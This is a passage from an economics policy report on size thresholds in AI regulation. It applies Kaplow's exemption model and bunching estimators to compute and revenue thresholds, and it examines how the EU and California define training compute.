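For this firm, the change in welfare equals the change in harm, because the other effects of shrinking cancel out. The firm saves 13 in compliance costs, 5 fixed and 1 for each of its eight units. But its profit before compliance costs also falls by 13, from 44 on eight units (80 in revenue minus 36 in production costs) to 31 on four. These amounts are equal because the firm is indifferent between shrinking and complying. A cost-benefit study that counted the compliance savings but left out the lost profit would overstate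 the welfare gain from the exemption by 13.

When shrinking reduces harm, society would gain if firms slightly more efficient than those that already shrink did so too. These firms stay large because their profits are higher that way and the harm falls on other people. Kaplow concludes that the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong.

### Finding the best exemption

Raising the exemption a little has two effects on welfare. Some regulated firms now find it worth shrinking, and the firms already at the threshold each produce slightly more. At the best exemption, if some firms are regulated and some are not, these effects cancel:

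(hR·qR − hN·qE) · g(γ₁) · s + ∫ [p − γc′(qE) − hN] g(γ) dγ = 0.

Here γ₁ is the indifferent firm's type, qR is what that firm makes if regulated, and g(γ) is the number of firms per unit of γ. The integral covers the cluster, which runs from 1.125 to 2.5 in the example. The term s is the speed at which γ₁ falls as the exemption rises:

s = [p − γ₁c′(qE)] / [c(qR) − c(qE)].

The numerator is the value of one more exempt unit to the indifferent firm, 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. The denominator is 32 − 8 = 24, so s is about 0.23.

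Suppose there are 1,000 firms per unit of γ, so the cluster contains 1,375 firms, and the government raises the exemption from 4 to 4.1. To a first approximation, 23 more firms shrink. Each clustered firm makes an extra 0.1 units. Another unit would raise such a firm's profit by between 0 and 5.5, or 2.75 on average, and would cause harm of hN.

| hN | hR | Welfare change from firms that shrink | Welfare change from firms already at 4 | Total |
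|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −92 | −34 | −126 |
| 3 | 2 | +92 | −34 | +57 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | +46 | −241 | −195 |

The government should raise the exemption when hN = 3 and hR = 2, but not when hN = 4.5 and hR = 2.5. In the first case, regulation isn't worthwhile, because it removes 1 of harm per unit but costs 1 per unit plus a fixed 5. In the second, it is worthwhile for a firm making 8 units, because it removes 16 of harm at a cost of 13. Shrinking to avoid regulation would still reduce that firm's harm from 20 to 18, but raising the exemption would also let the firms clustered at the threshold expand, which would add far more harm than the shrinking removes.

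The compliance costs K and k do not appear in the condition for the best exemption. They matter only indirectly, by changing which firm is indifferent. Raising K from 5 to 8.5 makes the firm with γ = 1 indifferent: it earns 32 either way, making 9 units if regulated and 4 if exempt. Whether the higher cost justifies a higher exemption depends on how many firms are near the new margin. Suppose again that hN is 3 and hR is 2, but that very efficient firms are rare, with only 100 per unit of γ below 1.1. At K = 5, raising the exemption to 4.1 still improves welfare by 57. At K = 8.5, the same change lowers welfare by 14, because only about two firms shrink in response, avoiding harm worth 11, while the clustered firms' extra output lowers welfare by 25.

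The best exemption threshold can be zero, however expensive compliance is. Suppose a unit of unregulated output sells for 10 and does 12 of harm, while a regulated unit does almost no harm. Every exempt unit is then a net loss to society, so it is better for a small firm to close if it cannot afford to comply.

A threshold can also do good without regulating anyone. Suppose the most efficient firm has γ = 1. Unregulated, it makes 10 units and earns 50. A threshold of 9.9 costs it only 0.005 in profit and, if hN is 3, prevents 0.3 of harm. The firm will keep shrinking to stay exempt until the threshold falls to about 4.6, so any threshold between 4.6 and 10 reduces output without covering any firm. Kaplow shows that such a threshold is sometimes the best available. By the same logic, Biden's 10^26 threshold could have been useful even though no model had yet reached it, but it could restrain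 only developers that would otherwise have exceeded it and that preferred a smaller model to the reporting duties.

### Adding taxes on output

Regulation with an exemption is crude because neither exempt nor regulated firms pay for the harm they still cause. Kaplow shows that two taxes on this harm would solve the problem completely. Unregulated firms would pay hN per unit, regulated firms would pay hR per unit, and each firm would choose whether to be regulated.

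Suppose hN = 3 and hR = 1. A regulated firm keeps 8 per unit after tax and compliance, so it makes 8/γ units and earns 32/γ − 5. An unregulated firm keeps 7 per unit, so it makes 7/γ units and earns 24.5/γ. The two profits are equal at γ = 1.5. More efficient firms, with γ below 1.5, choose regulation and make more than 5.33 units, while less efficient firms choose the higher tax and make less than 4.67. Because each firm pays for exactly the harm it does, its profit equals its net contribution to society. The choice that is best for the firm is therefore also best overall, and officials do not need to know any firm's γ.

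Under these taxes, a compulsory threshold between 4.67 and 5.33 would do no damage, because no firm wants to be in that range. An earlier draft, *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions and Corrective Taxes* (Kaplow 2013), describes the problems with thresholds outside it. A threshold of 6 would exclude firms with γ between 1.33 and 1.5 from regulation, although they want to be regulated and should be.

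If only exempt firms or only regulated firms are taxed, the tax has to be lower than the harm it is meant to cover, as long as some firms are above the threshold, some at it and some below. Taxing only exempt firms for their full harm pushes too many firms up into the regulated group, where the remaining harm is untaxed. Taxing only regulated firms for all of their remaining harm pushes too many down into exemption.

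Governments already use parts of this scheme for ordinary taxes. Wei and Wen (2023), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, study a sales tax on firms too small to pay the regular profit tax. They set its rate partly to stop larger firms from cutting their sales to qualify, and partly to keep small firms from leaving the formal economy. Firms also take on obligations voluntarily when they benefit from doing so. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2018), in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, found that almost half of British firms below the threshold for value-added tax registered anyway, while others kept their turnover just below it.

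For AI, the obstacle is setting the tax rates. A government would have to estimate the harm from a unit of compute or revenue, with and without safety duties, and nobody has a credible estimate.

### The missing middle

Economists call the empty range between 4 and 8 units a *missing middle*, a term that comes from research on poor countries with many small firms, a few large ones and little in between. Whether the gap is a sign of bad policy depends on what the government can observe.

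Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, made an early formal case for lighter rules on small firms. In their model, regulators tax harmful activity, and collecting the tax is costly for both the firm and the agency. If compliance is relatively cheaper for large firms, lighter treatment of small ones can sometimes leave some people better off and nobody worse off. But Kaplow points out that the government in their model can observe each firm's type. In the example, such a government could exempt every firm with γ above 2.5, regardless of its output. No firm could then gain by shrinking, and the government would not need an output threshold.

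Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011), in *Tax policy and the missing middle*, assumed that the government sees only firms' output. The government pays the same fixed amount to collect tax from any firm, so taxing very small firms may not be worth it. A firm above the cutoff pays tax on all its output. Some firms therefore shrink to the cutoff, which leaves a gap above it, the "missing middle", as in Kaplow's model. Dharmapala and colleagues proved that such a cutoff is still the best policy if an industry's tax revenue only slightly exceeds the cost of collecting it. A missing middle therefore does not prove that a threshold is in the wrong place. Even Kaplow's ideal pair of taxes leaves a gap, though a much smaller one.

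The two models give different results for very low exemption thresholds. Dharmapala and colleagues found that a threshold so low that only a handful of firms use it always reduces welfare, because those firms lose about as much by shrinking as they save in tax, and the government loses the revenue. In Kaplow's model, a firm that shrinks almost to nothing also eliminates almost all the harm it would still cause if regulated, so a very low threshold can help if it does not attract too many harmful small firms. Safety regulation is closer to Kaplow's case, since it aims to reduce harm, not raise revenue.

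Dharmapala and colleagues also studied narrowing the gap by charging less just above the cutoff. Under the best schedule, the smallest taxed firm pays the average net tax per unit only on its output above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 4 units, the smallest taxed firm produces 8, and the average net tax is 1 per unit, that firm would pay 4 instead of 8, plus the cost of collecting from it. The charge can't start from zero because the government would then spend money to collect almost nothing.

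California's law is similarly graded, because its revenue test spares smaller developers the strictest duties. This makes the notch at the compute threshold smaller for a start-up but adds another at the revenue threshold. *California SB 53*, a compliance guide from JD Supra, adds that once a developer passes the compute threshold for a model, it remains bound for that model even if it later uses less compute. A developer can therefore avoid the duties by limiting its compute only if it stops before reaching the threshold.

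### What carries over to AI

Compliance costs for AI models seem to be mostly fixed, as the usual argument for exempting small firms assumes. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of testing, documentation and quality management under a strict early draft of the European rules. Its figures add up to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. Using a hundred times the compute raised the compliance cost by only about 70 percent, while total investment in the model rose from €61 million to €2 billion. In Kaplow's terms, the fixed cost K is large compared with the variable cost k.

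The amounts are uncertain. The Future Society was arguing for strict rules, and its estimate left out any losses from delaying or limiting a release. Official figures are not much better. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and cites a Californian risk-assessment rule. The state estimated 120 hours of work in the first year, while two language models, asked to play compliance officers, projected 400 to 580. The models' projections are weak evidence too, but a more than threefold disagreement over a paperwork rule suggests that K is poorly known for frontier safety duties.

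Compliance may also get cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over much of the testing, reporting and monitoring that AI laws require, and propose rules that take effect only once these tools have lowered the cost. Cheaper compliance would weaken the incentive to shrink but not remove it. If K fell to zero in the example and k stayed at 1, the gap would still run from 4 to about 6.4 units, because a firm that crosses the threshold pays k on all its output. Cheaper compliance would not by itself justify a lower threshold, for the same reason that more expensive compliance does not justify a higher one.

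The serious problem is the assumption that harm is proportional to the quantity officials observe. This holds for a factory that halves its output without changing its methods, since its pollution also halves, but a developer that halves its training compute does not halve the danger of its model. The estimates by Mertens and colleagues imply that halving compute would lower a test score from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If danger moved in line with such scores, shrinking would reduce it by about 12 percent, and any package of duties that reduced danger by more than that would do more good than shrinking. The package in the story of Alder and Birch halves expected harm, so a firm that halved its compute to escape it would then cause about three-quarters more harm than if it had stayed above the threshold.

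Danger may instead rise faster than compute, if the worst abilities appear only in the largest models. Suppose harm grows with the square of output. When the indifferent firm shrinks, its harm then goes from 64hR to 16hN, which is a reduction if hN is less than four times hR. A threshold that keeps models smaller is then valuable even if the duties above it accomplish little. We cannot tell from test scores whether danger rises faster than compute, because a small rise in a score may be the difference between a model that fails at a cyberattack and one that succeeds.

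Developers can also cut measured compute without cutting harm in proportion. Let r be the share of a cut in compute that also cuts harm. When the indifferent firm goes from 8 to 4 measured units, its harm becomes hN(8 − 4r), which is less than 8hR only if r is greater than 2(1 − hR/hN). With hN = 3 and hR = 2, more than two-thirds of the cut must also reduce harm. With hN = 3 and hR = 1, r would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 suggests that r can be zero or negative. OpenAI had commercial reasons for using less training compute, but a developer could use the same methods to stay under a threshold.

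In the extreme case, a firm changes only its measured size. The firm with γ = 1 earns 50 if unregulated and 35.5 if regulated, so it would pay up to 14.5 to make 10 units look like 4. With hN = 3 and hR = 1, the harm it causes would rise from 9 to 30. Kaplow's reasons to welcome shrinking don't apply here, because the firm's actual size hasn't fallen.

A revenue threshold fits the model better when harms grow with use. A developer that holds down its revenue either serves fewer customers or charges them less, and serving fewer customers does reduce those harms.

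In Kaplow's model, all firms do the same harm per unit, and the regulator cannot see how efficiently each one produces. With AI, regulators mainly lack knowledge of the harm itself. This difference matters most if dangerous developers face higher compliance costs, which is likely, since they have more to fix. Suppose Alder is harmless and Birch is dangerous, both have γ = 1.05, and the duties have a fixed cost of 5 for Alder and 8.5 for Birch. Alder earns 33.6 if regulated and 31.6 if it shrinks to 4 units, so it accepts regulation. Birch would earn only 30.1 if regulated, so it shrinks to avoid regulation.

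When rules apply only to larger firms, customers may move to the exempt ones. In *Within-country leakage due to the exemption of small emitters from emissions pricing*, Kurz (2024) modelled carbon prices that apply only to larger polluters and found that raising the price increases emissions from exempt firms. The effect is stronger when the exemption depends on a fixed emissions threshold, because some firms keep their emissions just below it. Strict duties on the largest AI developers could likewise send business to a developer just under the threshold, particularly if its model is nearly as good and has fewer restrictions.

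European officials have a partial remedy because, as CSIS notes, they may designate a model that is below the compute line. Suppose a firm in the example that shrank to 4 units had a one-in-three chance of designation, which would cost it 9. Its expected profit would fall by 3, and the indifferent firm's γ would rise from 1.125 to about 1.27. Targeted designation could work better, as the example of Alder and Birch, both with a γ of 1.05, shows. Suppose officials had a 20 percent chance of spotting that Birch was dangerous, and designation would cost Birch 12.5 because of its higher fixed cost. Shrinking would then bring Birch an expected 29.1 instead of 31.6, less than the 30.1 it earns under regulation. Birch would stay above the threshold, and Alder's choice would not change.

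## Predicting and measuring bunching

Kaplow's model predicts a cluster of firms exactly at the threshold and an empty range above it. Real distributions are less clear-cut, but economists have found clusters of firms below many tax and regulatory thresholds, and they use the size of a cluster to estimate how much firms changed their behavior to avoid a rule. A regulator can apply the same reasoning before a threshold takes effect, to predict which developers will hold back to avoid crossing it, and afterwards, to check whether they did.

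### Notches and kinks

A firm's total cost jumps at a notch, while at a kink only the cost of each further unit rises. Both give firms a reason to stop at the threshold, as Kleven explains in the review *Bunching* (2016), but the reason is much stronger at a notch. Suppose that duties costing $20 million apply above 10^26 FLOP, and that 10^26 FLOP of chip time costs $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated. A developer that goes 1 percent over the threshold pays $0.7 million for the extra compute and $20 million for the duties. If the government instead created a kink by charging a 20 percent levy on compute above the threshold, the developer would pay a levy of $140,000.

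To predict who will stop at a notch, we need to know what the extra compute is worth. Test scores rise by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so suppose a developer's income does too. If its best plan without the rule is a run c times the size of the threshold, stopping at the threshold costs it

M × (c ln c − c + 1),

where M is the cost of enough compute to reach the threshold. The developer stops if this loss is smaller than the cost of the duties.

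| Threshold | M | Cost of duties | Planned runs that stop at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $70 million | $20 million | Up to 1.85 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 | $70 million | $5 million | Up to 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 10^25 | $7 million | $20 million | Up to 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^25 | $7 million | $5 million | Up to 2.4 × 10^25 |

Cutting the cost of the duties at 10^26 to a quarter only halves the range of affected runs, because a developer loses very little by departing slightly from its best plan. The same duties affect a wider range at the European threshold, where they are large compared with the cost of a run. These ranges are probably too wide, since M covers only chip time. If staff, experiments and other costs that grow with compute brought M to $350 million at 10^26, duties costing $20 million would affect only runs planned at up to about 1.36 × 10^26.

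The 20 percent levy would reduce planned runs between the threshold and 1.2 × 10^26 to the threshold. Larger runs would all shrink by a sixth, so the levy, unlike the notch, would leave no gap above the threshold.

Some notches have a range just above them, called a *dominated range*, that no firm should choose, whatever its prospects. For example, California's strictest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. If those duties cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $510 million would be better off with just under $500 million, even if it earned the last $10 million at no cost. The same is true of any revenue up to $520 million. Economists use the number of firms in the dominated range to infer how many did not respond to the incentive, though some of those firms may be growing fast and passing through.

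### The bunching estimator

To measure bunching, a researcher sorts firms by size into narrow bins and counts the firms in each. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the bins away from the threshold and extends it across the bins near the threshold, to estimate how many firms those bins would have held without the rule. The *excess mass* is the number of firms below the threshold beyond what the curve predicts, and the *missing mass* is the shortfall above the threshold. Emmanuel Saez proposed this method for kinks in 2010, and Kleven and Waseem extended it to notches in 2013, as Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) recount in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*.

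Suppose each bin covers $10 million of revenue and the curve predicts 100 firms in every bin near a threshold of $500 million. The researcher counts 160 firms in the bin just below the threshold, 70, 80 and 90 in the three bins above it, and 100 in each bin after that. The excess mass is 160 − 100 = 60 firms and the missing mass is 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 firms, so 60 firms appear to have moved from above the threshold to below it.

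The next step turns this number into a distance. If every firm within $6 million above the threshold had moved, that would also have been 60 firms. The average response is therefore $6 million, but this average includes firms that did not respond at all. The bin just above the threshold lies in the dominated range, and 70 of its expected 100 firms are still there, presumably because they could not easily adjust or did not notice the rule. If only 30 percent of firms were free to respond, their response must have been larger:

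response = B / [h × (1 − a)] = 60 / [100 × (1 − 0.7)] = 2 bins, or $20 million.

B is the excess mass, h is the expected number of firms per bin, and a is the share of firms that could not respond. An upper limit is $30 million, the distance at which the counts rejoin the curve.

In *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem developed this correction and applied it to income tax notches in Pakistan. They found large, sharp bunching even though most taxpayers in the dominated ranges did not respond. They also found that taxpayers' underlying sensitivity to tax was modest, but the notches were so steep that people who would hardly have reacted to an ordinary change in tax rates adjusted their incomes to avoid them. A safety regulator should likewise not assume that developers who would ignore a small levy on compute will ignore a threshold.

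The match between excess and missing mass does not confirm the result, because researchers commonly widen the range they exclude when fitting the curve until the two are equal. This assumes that the rule changes firms' size but does not close any of them. The method also depends on the curve being right. If firms clustered near $500 million for some other reason, the researcher would mistake them for bunchers. Data from years when the threshold did not exist are a good safeguard, where available.

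### Real shrinking and false reporting

We can't tell from a count of firms below a threshold whether they are smaller or only look smaller on paper. One of the best attempts to find out is *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015), which studied 285,570 Spanish firms reporting revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. In 1995, Spain's tax authority set up a special unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold faced the same tax rates and paperwork, but the unit had more auditors per firm, and they were better qualified.

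They found a clear cluster of firms with reported revenue below €6 million. The average response was to cut reported revenue by €94,000, or 1.6 percent. They estimated that the firms that bunched cut it by €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6 to 8.7 percent. The gap between the average and the lower estimate implies that about two-thirds of the firms just above the threshold had not responded to it.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez then looked at what the firms spent. If bunchers had really produced less, they would have been unusually productive for their size, with low spending on both materials and wages relative to revenue. Both ratios would then have jumped at €6 million, because the bunchers are all below it. The wage ratio did rise, from about 10 to 11 percent of revenue, but the materials ratio fell from almost 80 percent to 78. This pattern fits firms that hid revenue, overstated their purchases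 and understated their wages, each of which saves some tax. Lower output alone can't easily explain it, though some firms may also have cut their output.

Researchers disagree more sharply about French labour law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, and the number of firms drops abruptly between 49 and 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used this drop and the lower number of firms at all larger sizes to estimate that the rules are equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Because French wages do not fall easily, they estimated a total loss of 3.4 percent of GDP, compared with 1.3 percent if wages were fully flexible.

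The peak at 49 employees appears when employers declare their own size in tax documents. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* shows that it is not visible when researchers reconstruct firms' size from workers' social security records. Many employers seem to have 50 or more workers and declare 49. Researchers urge caution about cost estimates that assume firms comply with the law in IPP's French policy brief on the same discrepancy, *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*. Garicano and colleagues report that their results hold when they allow for evasion, but their largest figures depend on productive firms staying too small, and a firm that has 55 workers and declares 49 has not stayed small.

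Companies can also lower a proxy without lying or shrinking. American stock market rules depend on a company's *public float*, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) studied three thresholds in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*. Companies below $25 million could disclose less, those below $75 million did not need an outside audit of their internal controls, and newly listed companies below $700 million received both kinds of relief. Each threshold applied only in certain years, and Ewens and colleagues found bunching at all three in those years but none in other years.

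Companies kept their float down mainly by paying more cash to shareholders and borrowing to replace it. Their investment and the share of stock held by insiders did not change. Regulators saw a smaller float, but the businesses were the same size. A developer that stays under a compute threshold by changing its training method, without losing capability, would be doing something similar.

Share prices move unpredictably, so companies cannot hit a target float exactly and the clusters are blurred. Ewens and colleagues therefore compared cumulative counts, the number of companies below each size, with and without the rule. If every company up to a distance d above the threshold moves down to it, the gap between the two cumulative counts forms a triangle with base d and height f × d, where f is the expected number of companies per dollar of float. Its area is A = f × d²/2, so d = √(2A/f). This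 method uses the whole distribution around the threshold and works better than counting a spike when the sample is small or noisy. At the $75 million threshold, companies that would have had a float of up to about $95 million stayed below it.

The distance also gives an estimate of what the rules cost, because a company will not distort its finances if doing so costs more than complying. In the final version of the study, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) estimate that each set of rules costs companies near its threshold 1.2 to 1.8 percent of their market value. This figure subtracts any benefit the company gets from complying, such as cheaper capital, but leaves out benefits to the public. The fixed cost K of AI safety duties is poorly known, and an estimate based on what developers do would be more reliable than a survey, since firms have reason to exaggerate their costs.

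### What makes bunching large or small

The legal consequences of crossing a threshold can be a poor guide to how strongly firms will avoid it. Spain also had a revenue threshold below which firms paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching there. Spanish firms seem to have minded closer inspection more than a higher tax rate. AI developers may similarly mind outside access to their models more than paperwork, even if the paperwork costs more.

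The same threshold can also be a large notch for one firm and a benefit for another, as with British value-added tax (VAT). Suppose a firm spends £40,000 on supplies, plus £8,000 of VAT, and sells £80,000 of goods. If it registers for VAT, it can reclaim the £8,000. When its customers are businesses, it adds 20 percent to its prices and they reclaim the extra, so registering leaves it £8,000 better off before the cost of paperwork. When its customers are households and it cannot raise its prices, it owes £13,333 of its £80,000 in VAT, so registering leaves it £5,333 worse off.

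Liu and colleagues tested this explanation on 3.46 million annual records of British companies from 2004 to 2015. The threshold rose from £58,000 to £81,000 over that period, and the excess of companies just below it equalled the number normally expected in a turnover band about £1,400 wide. Among companies unlikely to register voluntarily, bunching was almost three times as large in the industries that sold most to households as in those that sold least. Among companies likely to register voluntarily, it was small in all industries. Forty-three percent of companies below the threshold had registered, mostly not by accident, since almost half of those registered in the first year were still registered and below the threshold three years later. A developer whose corporate customers insist on safety audits might likewise accept duties that a developer of consumer apps would avoid.

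Bunching also depends on how easily firms can adjust to a threshold. Germany exempted manufacturing plants that used more than 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year from most of an electricity levy, so plants had an incentive to use more. Gerster and Lamp (2024), in *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production*, found that few plants raised their consumption to qualify. Changing a plant's electricity use was costly, and claiming the exemption meant hiring accountants and documenting energy-saving measures. Only about three in four eligible plants claimed it. But the levy rose steeply in later years, and in a simulation with the levy at its 2017 level and no cost of claiming, bunching raised electricity use by 1,144 gigawatt-hours. A lack of bunching at a new threshold is therefore weak evidence that firms won't bunch once the duties become heavier or compliance consultants have learned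 the rules.

Making the proxy easier to trace can increase or reduce bunching, depending on the burden that applies above the threshold. In Spanish industries that sold less than 10 percent of their output to consumers, the average cut in reported revenue was €110,000 to €150,000, compared with only €60,000 to €70,000 for retailers, restaurants and hotels. Sales to businesses leave records that auditors can compare with the buyer's accounts, so firms that made such sales had more to fear from the special unit and tried harder to avoid it. Traceability increased bunching because the burden was scrutiny itself. Where the burden is something else, such as a works council, better records should reduce bunching, because a firm that declares 49 employees when it has 55 is more likely to get caught.

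This suggests that checking reported training compute against cloud providers' records would discourage developers from falsely reporting figures below the threshold, but not from actually using less compute.

### Whether AI developers bunch

We found no study that tests whether AI developers bunch below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and the public data could not support a convincing test. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates. CSIS, also using Epoch AI's data, counted only about 18 for May 2026. Models do not lose training compute after release, so the two counts probably differ because they included different models or because Epoch AI revised its estimates. This gap of about twelve models is far larger than the number of developers that could plausibly have bunched.

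With so few models, even perfect compute figures would be weak evidence of bunching. If the fifteen or so models between 10^25 and 10^26 would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale without any rule, about three of them would lie between 6.3 × 10^25 and 10^26. If three more developers had cut their runs to stay below the 10^26 threshold, that range would contain six. But when the expected number is three, chance alone produces six or more about 8 percent of the time. By comparison, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez had data on hundreds of thousands of firms, and even Ewens and colleagues had data on a few thousand.

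The figures are also far from perfect, because most developers of well-known commercial models do not disclose them, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes. If outsiders' estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, a model that stopped 5 percent short of 10^26 would have a 47 percent chance of appearing above it. The earlier calculation predicted that duties of $20 million would leave no models between 10^26 and 1.85 × 10^26, but with errors of this size, models that stayed below 10^26 would appear across most of that range. In Britain, Liu and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem because the turnover in their records did not quite match the legal definition, so they treated their estimates of bunching as a lower bound.

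A developer may also stay below a threshold for reasons unrelated to the law. Smaller models are cheaper to run, chips are scarce, and better training methods can reduce the compute a model needs, as they probably did for GPT-5. Reasoning training spread shortly before California's duties took effect, so a simple comparison of models before and after the law would confuse its effect with that of the new training methods. Engineers may also plan in round numbers, and both thresholds are round. Liu and colleagues found no clustering of British turnover at round figures, but studies of taxable income have found some. Researchers could check for a similar cluster just below 10^24, where none of the laws described above has a threshold.

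Forecasts are a poor substitute for the missing distribution. Kumar and Manning expect between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10^25. They extrapolated from models released between 2017 and 2023 and warn that their numbers will be too high if regulation discourages developers from releasing large models. A shortfall would suggest this effect, but it would have to be very large to be noticeable given such wide ranges.

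### Data that would allow a test

A proper test would need developers' own training compute totals for every sizeable model, including those well below the threshold. Heim and Koessler explain that EU rules require developers to notify the European Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP. These notifications alone could show that few models lie just above the threshold, but they would omit any models that developers kept just below it. The EU's basic duties start at 10^23 FLOP, so requiring developers to report compute from that point would cover models on both sides of the 10^25 threshold.

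Officials would also need a second source of data to tell whether developers had used less compute or only reported less. Cloud providers' usage records could serve this purpose, as social security records did in France. Test scores could also help, as spending ratios did in Spain. If models just below the threshold were much more capable than others with the same declared compute, their developers might be leaving some compute out of the count or using more efficient methods. A regulator would have reason to look more closely at those models in either case.

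Changes in the threshold would give the best evidence of whether it causes bunching. Britain raised its VAT threshold over the years, and Liu and colleagues found sharp bunching below it every year. A cluster with some other cause would have stayed where it was. If legislators move a compute threshold and a cluster of models moves with it, the law is very likely the cause.

The estimator needs only the number of models in each bin, but with so few models, many bins would hold just one, which competitors could easily identify even if an agency published only the counts. Regulators could instead give researchers confidential access to the data, as the Bank of Spain and the British tax authority did for the studies above. They could also look at individual developers' plans. If a developer had reserved chips for a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and cut it to 0.98 × 10^26 a month after a law passed,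 with no technical reason on file, that record would be better evidence of avoidance than any curve fitted to eighteen models.

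## How AI developers can stay below a threshold

A developer that cuts a planned run from 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to 0.98 × 10^26 trains a smaller model. It could instead keep the model's abilities and change what counts toward the threshold, which company the law applies to, or when and where it applies. These responses have different effects on risk.

| What changes | Does risk fall with the proxy? | Legal definition that answers it |
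|---|---|---|
| Real activity: a smaller model | Usually, though often by less than the compute | None needed, though the EU can still designate a dangerous small model |
| Mix of inputs: less of what is counted, more of what is not | Often not | A broad definition of cumulative compute; coverage of distilled models |
| Reporting: what the developer counts as training | No | A list of the activities that count and a margin of error |
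| Legal structure: which company trains the model or earns the revenue | No | Affiliates; groups acting in concert; models developed on another's behalf |
| Timing: when training, release or revenue falls | No, or only for a while | Duties that start with planned training and follow the model |
| Place of release | For local harms, but not for attacks that cross borders | "Placing on the market"; territorial scope |

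The AI developer Cohere warns in *The Limits of Thresholds* that compute thresholds could lead developers to game the number instead of reducing risk. Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly resistant to circumvention. Both can be right, because using less training compute usually produces a weaker model, but changing only the inputs or the compute count may not.

A developer will choose whichever response costs it least. Suppose duties cost $5 million and apply only to developers above both a compute and a revenue threshold, and a developer plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the earlier assumptions, stopping at 10^26 would cost it $7.6 million, so it would rather comply than shrink the model. But if it could move the model into a separate company with little revenue for $2 million, it would do that instead, and the model would be just as dangerous. A clause that adds up the revenue of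 related companies would make this developer comply, but a stricter definition of training compute would not.

### What counts as training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official account of which compute counts toward a threshold. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

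Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 on later training and 2 × 10^24 on generating private data, and keeps a tenth of that data. Its total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. If it could leave out the compute used to generate the discarded data, the total would be 8.7 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk would not apply.

Developers may leave out several other uses of compute:

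- safety tests and other diagnostic work;
- failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff how to train more efficiently;
- auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- the training of a parent model from which the developer distils a smaller one;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

Most of these exclusions have a practical reason. Nobody could say how much of a year's research belongs to one model, and counting safety tests would discourage developers from running them. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. But the exclusion covers all public synthetic data, including data the developer generated itself. A narrower version could apply only to data that unrelated parties produced.

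Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic does not reduce the total. The Commission accepts a developer's best estimate if it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, partly because developers have to make their estimates before training ends. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25. A stricter rule could exempt only developers whose estimates stay below the 10^25 threshold after adding the 30 percent margin, which would mean reporting less than about 7.7 × 10^24.

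California's definition is much shorter. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 has therefore crossed the threshold. The law does not mention synthetic data, so developers and courts will have to decide whether generating it is part of training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, regulators have so far relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

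Both definitions exclude the compute a model uses to answer questions. Ansari notes that even the most detailed technical proposal for the European threshold describes enforcement at that stage as an open problem.

### Modified models

When one company modifies another's model, lawmakers have to decide whether the modifier takes on the duties of a developer. The Commission asks whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. A company that exceeds this share when modifying a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new one and must notify the Commission.

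Four sets of rules give different results when a company takes a model that another firm trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and trains it further with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | Test | Does it cover the modifier? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than a third of the original compute, here 5 × 10^25 | Not by this measure |
| California SB 53, and New York's law as amended | The company has itself used more than 10^26 on the model | No, on the most natural reading |
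| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | At least 3 × 10^25, costing more than $10 million | Yes, at a cost of about $28 million |
| Leaked federal draft of 2026 | Original training plus later fine-tuning above 10^25 | Yes, on one reading |

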